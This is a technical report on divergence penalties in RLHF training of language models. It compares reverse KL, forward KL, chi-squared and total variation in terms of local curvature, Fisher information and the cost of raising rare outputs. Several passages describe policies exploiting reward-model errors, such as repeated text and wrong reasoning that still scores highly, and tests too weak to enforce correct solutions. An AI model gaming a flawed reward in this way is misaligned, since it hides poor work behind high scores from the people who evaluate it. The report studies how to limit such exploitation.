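# What divergence penalties make expensive: local geometry, rare and common outputs, and reward-model errors

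## Reference policies and the price of departing from one

A divergence penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of a fixed earlier version. Developers use it mostly when they train on a reward that they know to be imperfect. Training on the reward makes high-scoring outputs more likely, while the penalty limits how far the model changes. Training settles roughly where any further gain in reward would no longer exceed the added penalty. There are many ways to measure divergence, and they can give very different penalties for the same change.

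This report treats a language model as a *policy*, which is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. π(y) denotes the probability of output y, with the prompt omitted from the notation. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities.

Training from human feedback usually starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those comparisons by giving each output a score r̂(y). In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one output to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Adding the same constant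 to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't change the predictions, and it doesn't change the best penalized policy either.

### The penalized objective

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to raise

J(π) = E_π[r̂(y)] − β D(π, π₀).

The first term is the average score of outputs drawn from π. In the second, π₀ is the *reference policy*, D is a divergence (a number that is zero when the two policies agree and positive when they differ), and β is the penalty coefficient. A change that adds one unit of divergence increases the objective only if it raises the average score by more than β. The reference is often the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts, and it stays fixed while π changes.

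The second term is needed because the reward model makes mistakes. Let the reward error e(y) be the score an output gets minus its true value. A policy that maximizes r̂ alone can gain as much from a large positive error as from real quality, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for a penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to sparse preference data, which force the reward model to generalize to outputs unlike those in its data. The policy then moves toward those outputs and gets high scores for poor work. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his online textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert lists examples of such work: repeated text, sudden switches of language, floods of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches an extremely wrong answer.

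*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective does not depend on the starting model. With β > 0 it does, through the penalty D, but D depends only on π and π₀, not on e. D penalizes a departure toward a badly overrated output as much as an equally large departure toward a good one, so it protects against reward-model errors only to the extent that it penalizes changes more heavily where the reward model is wrong.

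Summing a divergence over every possible text is infeasible, so training code estimates it. For the usual penalty, the code samples an output from the current policy, scores its tokens under both the policy and the reference model, and takes the difference of the log-probabilities. The reward model normally gives one score at the end of the output, while the penalty accumulates token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that an unbiased estimate of the divergence can still produce biased gradients, depending on how the code uses it, and that set-ups with biased gradients can make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

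Ziegler and colleagues, who in 2019 were the first to apply human-feedback training to language models, chose a target divergence and used a controller to adjust the penalty coefficient β to reach it, as Lambert recounts in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. At each step the controller took the relative gap between the current divergence and the target, clipped it to ±0.2, and multiplied β by one plus a tenth of the result, so β could change by at most 2 per cent at a time. Runs with different random seeds ended at about the same divergence, which made them comparable. Most developers who keep the penalty have since gone back to a small constant β. The open-source library open-instruct, for example, uses 0.05.

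### Current practice

Lambert reports that in 2026 most implementations still penalize divergence from a reference policy when the reward is a learned model of human preferences. Many developers leave the penalty out when the reward is *verifiable*, meaning that a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), a typical example, presents the penalized objective as standard but sets β to zero, following other recent work. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, removes the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

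Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to exploitation than reward models. That is plausible for a mathematical answer with one correct value, but less so for agents. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to carry out tasks by typing commands in a terminal, with β = 0 and automatic tests as the reward. They had a language model judge the 14,601 tasks they first generated, and it marked 76.4 per cent as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. These labels come from a model, not a human audit, but a 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6 on one benchmark after training on the repaired set, compared with 59.8 after training on the unrepaired one. So a verifiable reward can have errors in the sense defined above, and training without a penalty depends more on the quality of the tests.

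Without the penalty, the policy does not necessarily diverge from the reference without limit. Lambert shows a training run of a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference rose and then levelled into a drift, which he calls a healthy shape. This is only one run, but he also cites work suggesting that training on a model's own samples favours solutions close to the starting policy.

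Developers have since introduced a different kind of limit, on divergence from the *sampling policy* rather than the reference policy. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) uses separate notation for the policy under training, the reference policy, and the sampling policy, which generated the current batch of data. The sampling policy is usually a slightly older copy of the policy under training. The two diverge because developers reuse each batch for several updates, and because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities even from identical parameters. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the divergence between these two policies and drop a token from the update when it would push that divergence past a threshold. Ivison and colleagues adopt this method with a threshold of 0.1. *GLM-5* instead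 discards tokens whose probabilities under the training and generation software differ by more than a factor of two.

Lambert thinks that in long tasks with many tool calls, drift from the sampling policy breaks training more than drift from the starting point does. He reports that in the terminal experiments a small penalty toward the reference made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, reports that a penalty helped in small models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end of each episode. A common training algorithm collapsed without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.04 stabilized it. The penalty measured divergence from the sampling policy because the experiment had no reference.

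A limit of this second kind does not replace the first, because the sampling policy changes during training. Each batch's limit is measured from the current sampling policy, so a thousand permitted steps can carry the policy a long way from π₀. The rest of the analysis concerns departures from the fixed reference, though much of the mathematics also applies to departures from the sampling policy.

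### f-divergences

Most of the divergences in use belong to one family. Let t = π(y)/π₀(y) be the *probability ratio* of an output, its new probability divided by its reference probability. An *f-divergence* applies a function f to every ratio and averages the results under the reference policy:

D_f(π, π₀) = Σ π₀(y) f(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. These two conditions do the necessary work. Because both sets of probabilities sum to one, the average of t under π₀ is always exactly 1, and for a convex f the average of f(t) is never less than f at the average, which is zero. The same fact means that f is not unique: adding any multiple of t − 1 to it leaves the divergence as it was.

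| Divergence | f(t) | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | t log t | Σ π log(π/π₀) |
| Forward KL | −log t | Σ π₀ log(π₀/π) |
| Chi-squared penalty | ½(t − 1)² | ½ Σ (π − π₀)²/π₀ |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | ½ Σ \|π − π₀\| |

Wu and colleagues list the same four, but write the chi-squared function as (t − 1)². The factor of ½ here gives it the same curvature at t = 1 as the two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which makes the comparison fair. Including the factor is equivalent to rescaling β.

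The names of the two KL divergences cause confusion. Here *reverse KL* always means KL(π‖π₀), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference, and *forward KL* always means KL(π₀‖π). Reverse KL averages over the new policy's outputs, while forward KL averages over the reference's. Reverse KL is the usual penalty in training from human feedback. Other authors define the terms relative to a "target" distribution, and the target varies. In a single chapter, Lambert first uses "reverse KL" for the penalty toward the reference policy and then for the whole penalized objective, which he rewrites as a divergence from a reward-weighted version of that policy. The letter P stands for the new policy in the first passage and for the target in the second. Both usages are correct, but they can refer to different pairs of distributions, so a conclusion about "reverse KL" in one sense may not apply to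 the other.

Forward KL also turns up in training under another name. Suppose a developer draws outputs from the reference policy and adds an ordinary supervised loss on them, the average of −log π(y). Then

E_π₀[−log π(y)] = KL(π₀‖π) + H(π₀),

where H(π₀), the entropy of the reference, does not depend on π. The supervised loss and the forward KL therefore have the same gradient, and a supervised term with weight γ is a forward-KL penalty with coefficient γ, up to a constant. Lambert gives the same derivation for fine-tuning on a dataset, with the data distribution in place of π₀. That substitution matters for the best-known case. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained from human feedback, added a supervised term on text from the pretraining corpus, which penalizes forward KL from the corpus and not from the reference policy.

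### Three measures of one change

Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs, with reference probabilities of 0.70 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.009999 for C and 0.000001 for D. A and B are the ordinary answers. C appears about once in a hundred samples, and D about once in a million. Real prompts have vastly more possible outputs, nearly all of them individually rare, but four are enough to show how the measures differ.

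Three natural measures of how much an output's probability has changed are the difference between the new and old probabilities (the *mass moved*), their ratio t, and the logarithm of t. The table shows all three for separate changes in the probabilities of B, C and D, with A's probability adjusted each time to keep the total at 1.

| Change | Mass moved | Probability ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
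| B rises from 0.29 to 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| C falls from 0.009999 to 0.000001 | 0.009998 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| D rises from 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.000999 | 1,000 | 6.91 |

The change to B moves the most probability mass, a hundred times as much as the change to D. D has the largest ratio, and C has the log-ratio furthest from zero. The ratio and log-ratio rank C and D differently because a ratio cannot fall below zero. Removing an output moves the ratio t from 1 to 0, the same distance as doubling its probability, whereas on the logarithmic scale a thousandfold cut is as far from zero as a thousandfold rise.

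This already matters in practice for limits on drift from the sampling policy. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. PPO, a common training method, typically stops rewarding a change once the ratio of new to old probability leaves the range 0.8 to 1.2. It blocks the first change, which has a ratio of 100, but can allow the second, which has a ratio of about 0.81. A limit of 0.1 on the probability mass moved would instead allow the first change, which moves less than 0.001, and block the second, which moves 0.19. Qi and colleagues argue that mass is the better guide, and their experiments support this for training stability. That doesn't settle whether mass is the better guide for reward errors. Over a million responses, the change to D in the table raises its expected appearances from about one to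 about a thousand, which matters if D is harmful, even though little mass has moved.

Each divergence builds on one of these measures. Total variation is the mass moved, added up over all outputs and halved so that a transfer from one output to another counts once. It equals half the average of |t − 1| under the reference. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this identity and also describes total variation as the fraction of pairs that disagree when samples from the two policies are paired to agree as often as possible. For the change to B, that is one pair in ten. The chi-squared penalty squares t − 1 before averaging, so a single enormous ratio can dominate it. The two KLs average log-ratios but weight them by different policies' probabilities, which matters a great deal for an output like C that the new policy has almost stopped producing.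 When every ratio stays close to 1, the choice among the two KLs and the chi-squared penalty hardly matters, because all three reduce to the same quadratic form.

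## Why smooth divergences agree on small changes

When every probability ratio stays close to 1, an f-divergence depends only on the shape of f near 1. A smooth curve looks like a parabola up close, so for small changes every smooth f-divergence is approximately a weighted sum of squares, with the same weights for all of them.

### Expanding around a ratio of 1

Let δ(y) = π(y) − π₀(y) be the change in an output's probability, so that its ratio is t = 1 + δ(y)/π₀(y). Near t = 1, Taylor's formula gives

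f(t) ≈ f(1) + f′(1)(t − 1) + ½ f″(1)(t − 1)².

To get the divergence, multiply each term by π₀(y) and sum over outputs. The constant term vanishes because f(1) = 0. The first-order term becomes f′(1) Σ δ(y), which also vanishes, because the changes in probability must sum to zero. What remains is

D_f(π, π₀) ≈ ½ f″(1) Σ δ(y)²/π₀(y).

The choice of f now matters only through f″(1). The second derivative f″(t) is 1/t for reverse KL, 1/t² for forward KL and 1 everywhere for the chi-squared penalty, so all three equal 1 at t = 1. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, calls a divergence with f″(1) = 1 canonical. Dividing any smooth f-divergence by its f″(1) makes it canonical.

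The table uses the four-output example again to compare a small increase in B's probability, from its reference value of 0.29, with the larger increase from before. In both cases, the added probability comes from A. The chi-squared penalty equals the quadratic form exactly.

| New probability of B | Chi-squared penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.000244 | 0.000242 | 0.000241 | 0.01 |
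| 0.39 | 0.0244 | 0.0231 | 0.0220 | 0.10 |

The three smooth divergences agree to within about 1 per cent for the small change but differ by about 11 per cent for the larger one. A tenfold larger shift increases each of them roughly a hundredfold, but total variation only tenfold.

The two KLs agree on small changes even though they average over different policies. Sason (2018) explains why in *On f-Divergences*. Swapping the two arguments of an f-divergence is the same as replacing f(t) with t f(1/t), and these two functions have the same second derivative at 1.

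Differences in f″(1) matter when comparing penalties at the same β. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two policies from their midpoint, has f″(1) = ¼, so at equal β it penalizes small changes a quarter as much as reverse KL. Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, study a skewed version whose curvature is α(1 − α), where α sets the skew. They used it on four benchmark datasets to keep a model's predictions stable when its inputs change slightly, and accuracy was best near α = ½, where the curvature is largest. Since the skew changes the penalty's strength as well as its shape, this result may be more about how strong a penalty should be than about which divergence to use.

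### Fisher information

Training does not set a language model's output probabilities one by one. It changes the parameters θ, and each parameter affects many outputs. A small step dθ changes the log-probability of output y by about dθᵀ∇log π(y), where ∇ denotes the slopes with respect to each parameter. For small changes this is also the relative change δ(y)/π₀(y). Putting it into the quadratic form, with f″(1) = 1, gives

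D ≈ ½ dθᵀ F dθ, where F = E_π₀[∇log π(y) ∇log π(y)ᵀ].

F is the *Fisher information matrix*. Its entry for parameters i and j is the product of the log-probability's slopes in those two parameters, averaged over outputs of the reference policy. For a model with 7 billion parameters, F would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the full matrix is useful for reasoning, but training code doesn't compute it.

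The word "information" refers to how easily an observer could use samples to tell the two policies apart. Reverse KL is the average log-ratio over samples drawn from the new policy. It measures the average evidence per sample for the new policy over the old, in nats if the logarithm is natural. When B rises from 0.29 to 0.30, each sample provides about 0.00024 nats on average, so an observer would need about 12,000 samples to collect 3 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1.

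Equal steps in the parameters can incur very different penalties. Suppose a policy has a separate logit (the score that a model converts into a probability) for each output. The diagonal entry of F for one output's logit is π₀(1 − π₀), which is about 0.21 for B and one in a million for D. Raising D's logit by 0.1 adds almost no penalty, because D stays extremely rare.

The penalty on a step dθ is exactly zero if the step leaves every output's probability unchanged, because every term in the average is then zero. Examples are adding the same constant to all the logits and, in networks with rectified-linear units, doubling the weights into a unit while halving the weights out of it. These steps are harmless, but training code averages the penalty over the training prompts, so a step that changes the model's behaviour only on other prompts also has zero penalty, however large the change. Neither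 F nor the divergence depends on the reward error, so any resemblance between F and the reward model's uncertainty must have another source.

### Chentsov's theorem

A theorem of Nikolai Chentsov extends this result to divergences outside the f family. Wilde (2025), in *Quantum Fisher information matrices from Rényi relative entropies*, states that any divergence meeting three conditions has the Fisher information as its second-order matrix, up to a constant factor. The divergence must be twice differentiable, be zero only when the two distributions are identical, and obey the *data-processing inequality*. This inequality means that applying the same procedure to the outputs of both policies, such as recording only their lengths, can never increase the divergence between them.

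A short calculation shows where the weight 1/π₀ comes from. Suppose the local cost has the form Σ w(π₀(y)) δ(y)² for some unknown weight w, and a program adds a trailing space to one of the answers with probability 1/2. This splits the answer into two versions, each with half the reference probability and half the change. Neither adding the space nor deleting it can increase the divergence, so the divergence must stay the same. That requires 2w(π₀/2)(δ/2)² = w(π₀)δ², or w(π₀/2) = 2w(π₀). Halving the probability must therefore double the weight, which is true of w = 1/π₀.

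The plain sum of squares Σ δ² fails this test. If three outputs change by 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2, the sum is 0.06, but merging the first two outputs raises it to 0.08. A penalty based on this sum would depend on whether the developer counted two spellings of an answer as one output or two. The theorem also doesn't cover penalties on the distance between parameter vectors, because those penalties don't depend on the output distributions.

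The Rényi divergences are an example of a family that is not made of f-divergences but still obeys the theorem. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α),

and it approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give its local form for a single parameter, which is α/2 times the Fisher information times the squared step. For small changes, a Rényi penalty of order 2 with coefficient β is therefore the same as a reverse-KL penalty with coefficient 2β.

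Total variation is the exception among the four penalties in the earlier table because its function ½|t − 1| has a corner at t = 1, where the expansion needs a second derivative. Sason's results include an exact scaling rule for mixtures. If the new policy puts weight λ on some other distribution and 1 − λ on the reference, the chi-squared penalty is proportional to λ², while total variation is proportional to λ. Total variation therefore penalizes very small changes far more heavily than the smooth divergences do.

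### Linear reward, curved penalty

The average score Σ π(y) r̂(y) is linear in the output probabilities, so moving them twice as far in the same direction changes the score by twice as much. Without a penalty, a direction that raises the score keeps raising it at the same rate until some probability reaches zero, and the best policy puts all its mass on the highest-scoring outputs. The penalty supplies all of the objective's curvature in the probabilities, so it determines where the best policy lies between the reference and that extreme. As a function of a network's weights, the average score can curve too, because the probabilities are not linear in the weights.

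A smooth penalty has zero slope at the reference policy. A small step of size ε can raise expected reward in proportion to ε, while the penalty grows only in proportion to ε², so any difference in scores will move the policy at least a little, whatever the value of β. With total variation, by contrast, moving mass m from one output to another adds a penalty of βm and raises expected reward by m times the difference in their scores. The best policy therefore stays exactly at the reference until some two scores differ by more than β.

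The penalty for a small step is negligible only when the step starts at the reference. Sason calculates the chi-squared divergence for a small step from another distribution and finds that the change in divergence is generally proportional to the size of the step. Once training has moved the policy away from the reference, each further step in the same direction therefore adds noticeably to the penalty.

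The quadratic form also gives the penalty for changing each output's probability. Raising it by a fixed amount m adds a penalty of m²/(2π₀), which is inversely proportional to the output's reference probability π₀. Raising it by a fixed percentage, so that t = 1 + u, adds ½u²π₀, which is directly proportional to π₀. The table applies both formulas to the example, leaving out the small penalty for the matching fall in A's probability.

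| Output | Reference probability | Cost of adding 0.0000001 | Cost of a 10 per cent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.29 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| C | 0.009999 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| D | 0.000001 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Adding a small amount of probability to D incurs about 290,000 times the penalty of adding the same amount to B, but raising D's probability by a small percentage incurs only about 1/290,000 of the penalty of raising B's by the same percentage. The reward from raising an output also depends on how common the output is, so neither column alone shows whether the penalty protects rare outputs.

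Setting the two against each other settles the matter. At the best policy, moving a little mass between any two outputs must bring no net gain, so r̂(y) − βδ(y)/π₀(y) has the same value for every output. Since the changes sum to zero, that value is the average score under the reference, r̄, and

δ(y)/π₀(y) = (r̂(y) − r̄)/β.

The relative change in an output's probability does not depend on its reference probability. An output that scores 0.1β above average becomes 10 per cent more likely, whether it is B or D. If the reward model overrates a rare output by e, that output's ratio rises by e/β. A common output's ratio rises slightly less, because its error also raises the average. For small changes, no smooth divergence protects a rare output more than a common one in relative terms.

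### The cost of longer answers

Many reward errors depend on a feature that varies across responses, such as length. Suppose lengths under the reference policy are normally distributed, and training raises the mean by s standard deviations without changing the spread. This is an idealization, since lengths cannot be negative.

Let x be a response's length, measured in standard deviations from the old mean. The log-ratio of the new density to the old is sx − s²/2. Reverse KL averages this over the new policy, under which x has mean s, giving s² − s²/2 = s²/2. Van Erven and Harremoës quote a general formula for the Rényi divergence of order α between normal distributions. Here it gives αs²/2, which matches the reverse KL result at α = 1.

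If responses average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, raising the average to 350 gives a divergence of 0.125 nats, and raising it to 400 gives 0.5 nats. With the coefficient β = 0.05 that open-instruct uses, the shift to 400 subtracts only 0.025 from the objective. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the full text distributions is at least s²/2. It equals s²/2 when the policy reweights responses by length alone, and can be larger if the policy also changes other things.

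Both KLs give this result for a shift of any size. The other divergences match it only when the shift is small. The chi-squared penalty for the same shift is ½(exp(s²) − 1), which follows from a formula in *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (Nielsen and Nock, 2013).

| Shift in standard deviations | Either KL | Chi-squared penalty | Total variation |
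|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.142 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.859 | 0.383 |

Total variation starts eight times as large as the others but ends below them, because it grows only linearly at first and cannot exceed 1.

### How much reward a small divergence can buy

The gain in average score is Σ δ(y) r̂(y). Subtracting r̄ from every score changes nothing, because the δ's sum to zero, so the gain is also the average under π₀ of (δ/π₀)(r̂ − r̄). That is the covariance between the probability ratio and the score. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the ratio is the square root of Σ δ²/π₀, which is √(2D) for small changes. Hence

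largest gain ≈ √(2D · Var r̂),

where the variance is taken over outputs of the reference policy. The policy reaches this limit when the relative changes are proportional to r̂ − r̄, as they are in the solution above. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.005 can buy a gain of 0.1, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

The length example reaches the limit exactly. If the score is normally distributed and training shifts it up by s standard deviations, the gain is s standard deviations and the divergence is s²/2.

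*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports this square-root pattern. During training, the reward-model score rose roughly linearly with √KL(π‖π₀), which the paper takes as a sign that most of the training stayed in the small-change regime. Small changes would produce such a line, but the line doesn't rule out large ones, because a normally distributed score gives the same line for shifts of several standard deviations, where many ratios are far from 1.

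The same paper also suggests a stronger claim, that the line might be an upper bound on the reward attainable at a given KL. The covariance argument proves such a bound for small changes, with a slope of √2 times the standard deviation of the score. The bound holds for changes of any size under the chi-squared penalty, but under reverse KL it can fail at larger divergences when very high scores are more common than in a normal distribution.

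The variance in the formula is the variance of the reward model's score, including its errors. Suppose that true value and reward error are uncorrelated under the reference policy and have equal variance. Then, for a small divergence, half of the best policy's gain in score comes from real improvement and half from error. Both halves grow with √D, so true quality rises along with the score. With errors like these, overoptimization, in which true quality stalls or falls, has to begin outside the small-change regime.

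### Where the approximation fails

Sason gives an error bound that shows how small a change must be for the quadratic form to be accurate. If every ratio lies within ε of 1, the relative error is at most the largest difference between f″(t) and f″(1) over that range, divided by f″(1). For ratios between 0.9 and 1.1, the error is below about 11 per cent for reverse KL and about 23 per cent for forward KL. Every output must meet the condition, so the thousandfold rise in D from the earlier example breaks it even though little mass moves.

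The next term in the expansion shows which way the divergences separate. It is

(f‴(1)/6) Σ δ(y)³/π₀(y)²,

and f‴(1) is −1 for reverse KL, −2 for forward KL and 0 for the chi-squared penalty. Call the sum S. Reverse KL then differs from the quadratic form by −S/6 and forward KL by −S/3, the coefficients that Nielsen and Hadjeres (2019), in *On power chi expansions of f-divergences*, derive for the two cases.

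Unlike the squared term, S can be positive or negative. It is positive when a few outputs become much more likely and many become slightly less so. The chi-squared penalty is then the largest of the three and forward KL the smallest. S is negative when the policy sharply cuts a few outputs and spreads their probability over the rest, which makes forward KL the largest and chi-squared the smallest. As Nielsen and Hadjeres point out, S can also be zero for policies that differ. With two equally likely outputs, the cubes always cancel, so the fourth-order terms determine the ranking.

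Nielsen and Nock give an example using a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Suppose it describes the number of lists in a response, and training halves the average from 0.6 to 0.3. Responses with several lists become much rarer, so S is negative. The table adds the opposite change, calculated from the same formulas.

| Change in the average count | Chi-squared penalty | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
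|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.116 |
| From 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.116 | 0.092 |

Both rows follow the order that the sign of S predicts, but the size of the correction is less reliable. For the halving, Nielsen and Nock find that the third-order term improves the estimate of forward KL only from 0.081 to 0.091, and that the sum through the fifteenth order still gives 0.115. For the doubling, the third-order estimate of reverse KL is −0.037, although a divergence cannot be negative.

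Adding more terms does not make the estimate accurate when some ratios are large, because the Taylor series of the logarithm around 1 converges only for ratios up to 2. For example, when a normal distribution shifts by one standard deviation, reverse KL is exactly 0.5, but its successive approximations, from the sums that Nielsen and Hadjeres list, are 0.86, −1.46 and 26.6. By the tenth order, the sum that corresponds to S has reached about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. Nearly all of that sum comes from a handful of very long responses that the reference policy hardly ever produces.

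A reward model that badly overrates a few rare outputs pushes the policy toward changes with positive S. The chi-squared penalty then restrains the policy most and forward KL least, and the gap between them widens as the ratios grow.

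## What a large change costs under each divergence

When an output's ratio is far from 1, its penalty depends on the whole curve f, and the curvature at t = 1 says little about it. Comparing the curves takes one preliminary step, because adding a multiple of t − 1 to f changes how the total divides among the outputs, though not the total itself. Shannon removes this ambiguity by requiring f′(1) = 0, so that each smooth curve touches zero at t = 1 and rises on both sides:

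- reverse KL: t log t − t + 1
- forward KL: t − 1 − log t
- chi-squared penalty: ½(t − 1)²

The function for total variation is still ½|t − 1|. An output with reference probability p now contributes p f(t) to the divergence, and this contribution is never negative. At t = 10,000, f is about 82,000 for reverse KL, 10,000 for forward KL, 50 million for the chi-squared penalty and 5,000 for total variation.

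### Raising a rare output

Suppose training raises an output from a tiny probability p to a much larger probability ε, so that t = ε/p. Multiplying each f by p gives the output's contribution:

- reverse KL: ε log(ε/p) − ε + p ≈ ε(log(ε/p) − 1)
- forward KL: ε − p − p log(ε/p) ≈ ε
- chi-squared penalty: (ε − p)²/(2p) ≈ ε²/(2p)
- total variation: ½(ε − p) ≈ ε/2

Other outputs must lose the same amount of probability. If those outputs are common, their ratios stay near 1 and the three smooth penalties add only a small quadratic term. Total variation increases by another ε/2, to ε.

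The table shows the results of the exact formulas for the running example, where the reference probabilities are 0.70 for A, 0.29 for B and one in a million for D. In both columns, 0.01 of probability mass moves out of A.

| Penalty | From A to B | From A to D | D's cost relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.00024 | 0.010 | 42 |
| Reverse KL | 0.00024 | 0.082 | 340 |
| Chi-squared | 0.00024 | 50 | 205,000 |
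| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The smooth penalties have similar values for B but differ by up to a factor of 5,000 for D. The chi-squared penalty equals the quadratic form exactly, so its value of 50 for D is also the Fisher-information estimate for all three penalties. That estimate is about 600 times the actual reverse-KL penalty and about 5,000 times the forward-KL penalty. For small changes, adding mass to D is penalized 290,000 times as heavily as adding it to B. Under reverse KL, the usual penalty, most of that difference is gone by the time D reaches one response in a hundred. With β = 0.05, the move to D subtracts 2.5 from the objective under the chi-squared penalty but only 0.004 under reverse KL.

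The penalties also differ in how much they depend on D's rarity. If D had been a thousand times rarer, the chi-squared penalty for the move would be 50,000 and the reverse KL penalty would be 0.15. The forward KL penalty would still be 0.010, because D's contribution is almost exactly ε however small p is.

The next table follows D further, with every other output shrinking in proportion.

| New probability of D | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
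|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0000067 | 0.000014 | 0.000041 |
| 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.0059 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.2 | 125,000 |
| 1 | infinite | 13.8 | 500,000 |

In the last row, the policy produces only D. Van Erven and Harremoës give a simple rule for such cases. If the new policy is the reference restricted to a set of outputs with reference probability Q, the reverse KL is −log Q. D has a reference probability of one in a million, so its reverse KL is the logarithm of a million, or 13.8 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty for complete collapse onto D is therefore 0.69 units of reward.

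### Removing an output

At t = 0 the curves equal 1 for reverse KL, ½ for chi-squared and infinity for forward KL. Removing an output of small probability p therefore adds a penalty of about p under reverse KL and p/2 under chi-squared. Under forward KL the penalty is infinite, so no finite reward can offset it. Under total variation the penalty is p, counting the probability that other outputs gain. Removing C, which starts with a probability of about 0.01, adds a penalty of 0.010 under reverse KL, and adding the same mass to D gives a penalty eight times as large. Under chi-squared the two penalties are 0.005 and 50.

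Reverse KL penalizes a policy lightly for dropping a few rare outputs and fairly heavily for dropping nearly everything. An output with π(y) = 0 contributes nothing to Σ π log(π/π₀), but its probability goes to other outputs, and their terms rise. Some descriptions of reverse KL overlook this rise. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, concludes from the zero term that a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty. By the rule above, the penalty is −log 0.70, or 0.36 nats, for collapse onto A, and 6.9 nats for collapse onto one of a thousand equally likely answers.

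The forward KL penalty is infinite if C's probability reaches zero, but it grows only logarithmically as the probability approaches zero. Cutting C from about one in a hundred to one in a million gives a penalty of 0.082, the mirror image of raising D. Cutting it to one in a trillion, which eliminates C for every practical purpose, gives a penalty of 0.22. A language model with finite logits never assigns exactly zero probability, so in practice it faces only this slowly growing penalty.

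*TMPO* also derives a diversity guarantee from Pinsker's inequality: if the forward KL is below δ, no output's probability changes by more than √(δ/2). Reverse KL gives the same guarantee, although *TMPO* says it cannot, because the inequality bounds total variation, which is symmetric. The guarantee is also weak for rare outputs. At a divergence of 0.02, it allows changes of up to 0.1, so any output with a probability below 10 per cent could disappear without violating the bound.

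*ARMOR* (2026) measured both KLs during reinforcement learning of language models with a reverse-KL penalty. Raising β cut the reverse KL drastically, while the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed large. Such a gap is expected when a policy makes some of the reference's behaviour much rarer. For example, if a policy makes a tenth of the reference's behaviour a thousand times rarer and changes nothing else, the reverse KL is 0.10 and the forward KL is 0.60. *ARMOR* attributes the gap to lost reasoning paths, which is consistent with this example, though a large forward KL alone doesn't show whether the lost paths were useful.

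### "Mode-seeking" and "mass-covering"

Textbooks summarize these asymmetries with two labels. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because a distribution fitted with it settles on one peak of its target, and forward KL is called "mass-covering" because the fitted distribution spreads over all the peaks. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses both labels as standard terms and refers readers to Bishop's machine-learning textbook and to Thomas Minka.

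*Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) examines how to approximate a complicated distribution with a simple one. In its main example, a single bell curve must approximate a target with two bell-shaped peaks, one tall and narrow and the other low and wide. Reverse KL and the divergences beyond it favour a curve on the peak with more total mass, which need not be the taller one, while divergences at the other end of the range favour a curve stretched across both peaks.

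In a smaller example from Minka, two yes-or-no variables always agree, with probability 1/4 that both are "no" and 3/4 that both are "yes". The approximation must treat them as independent. With forward KL, the best fit keeps each variable's own probabilities, so it assigns 1/16 to two noes, 9/16 to two yeses, and 3/16 to each of the mixed pairs, which never occur in the target. Reverse KL is infinite if the approximation gives any probability to a mixed pair, so its best fit puts all the probability on two yeses. Neither fit matches the target because independent variables cannot. Minka concludes that no approximation is inherently better and that the choice depends on which properties matter.

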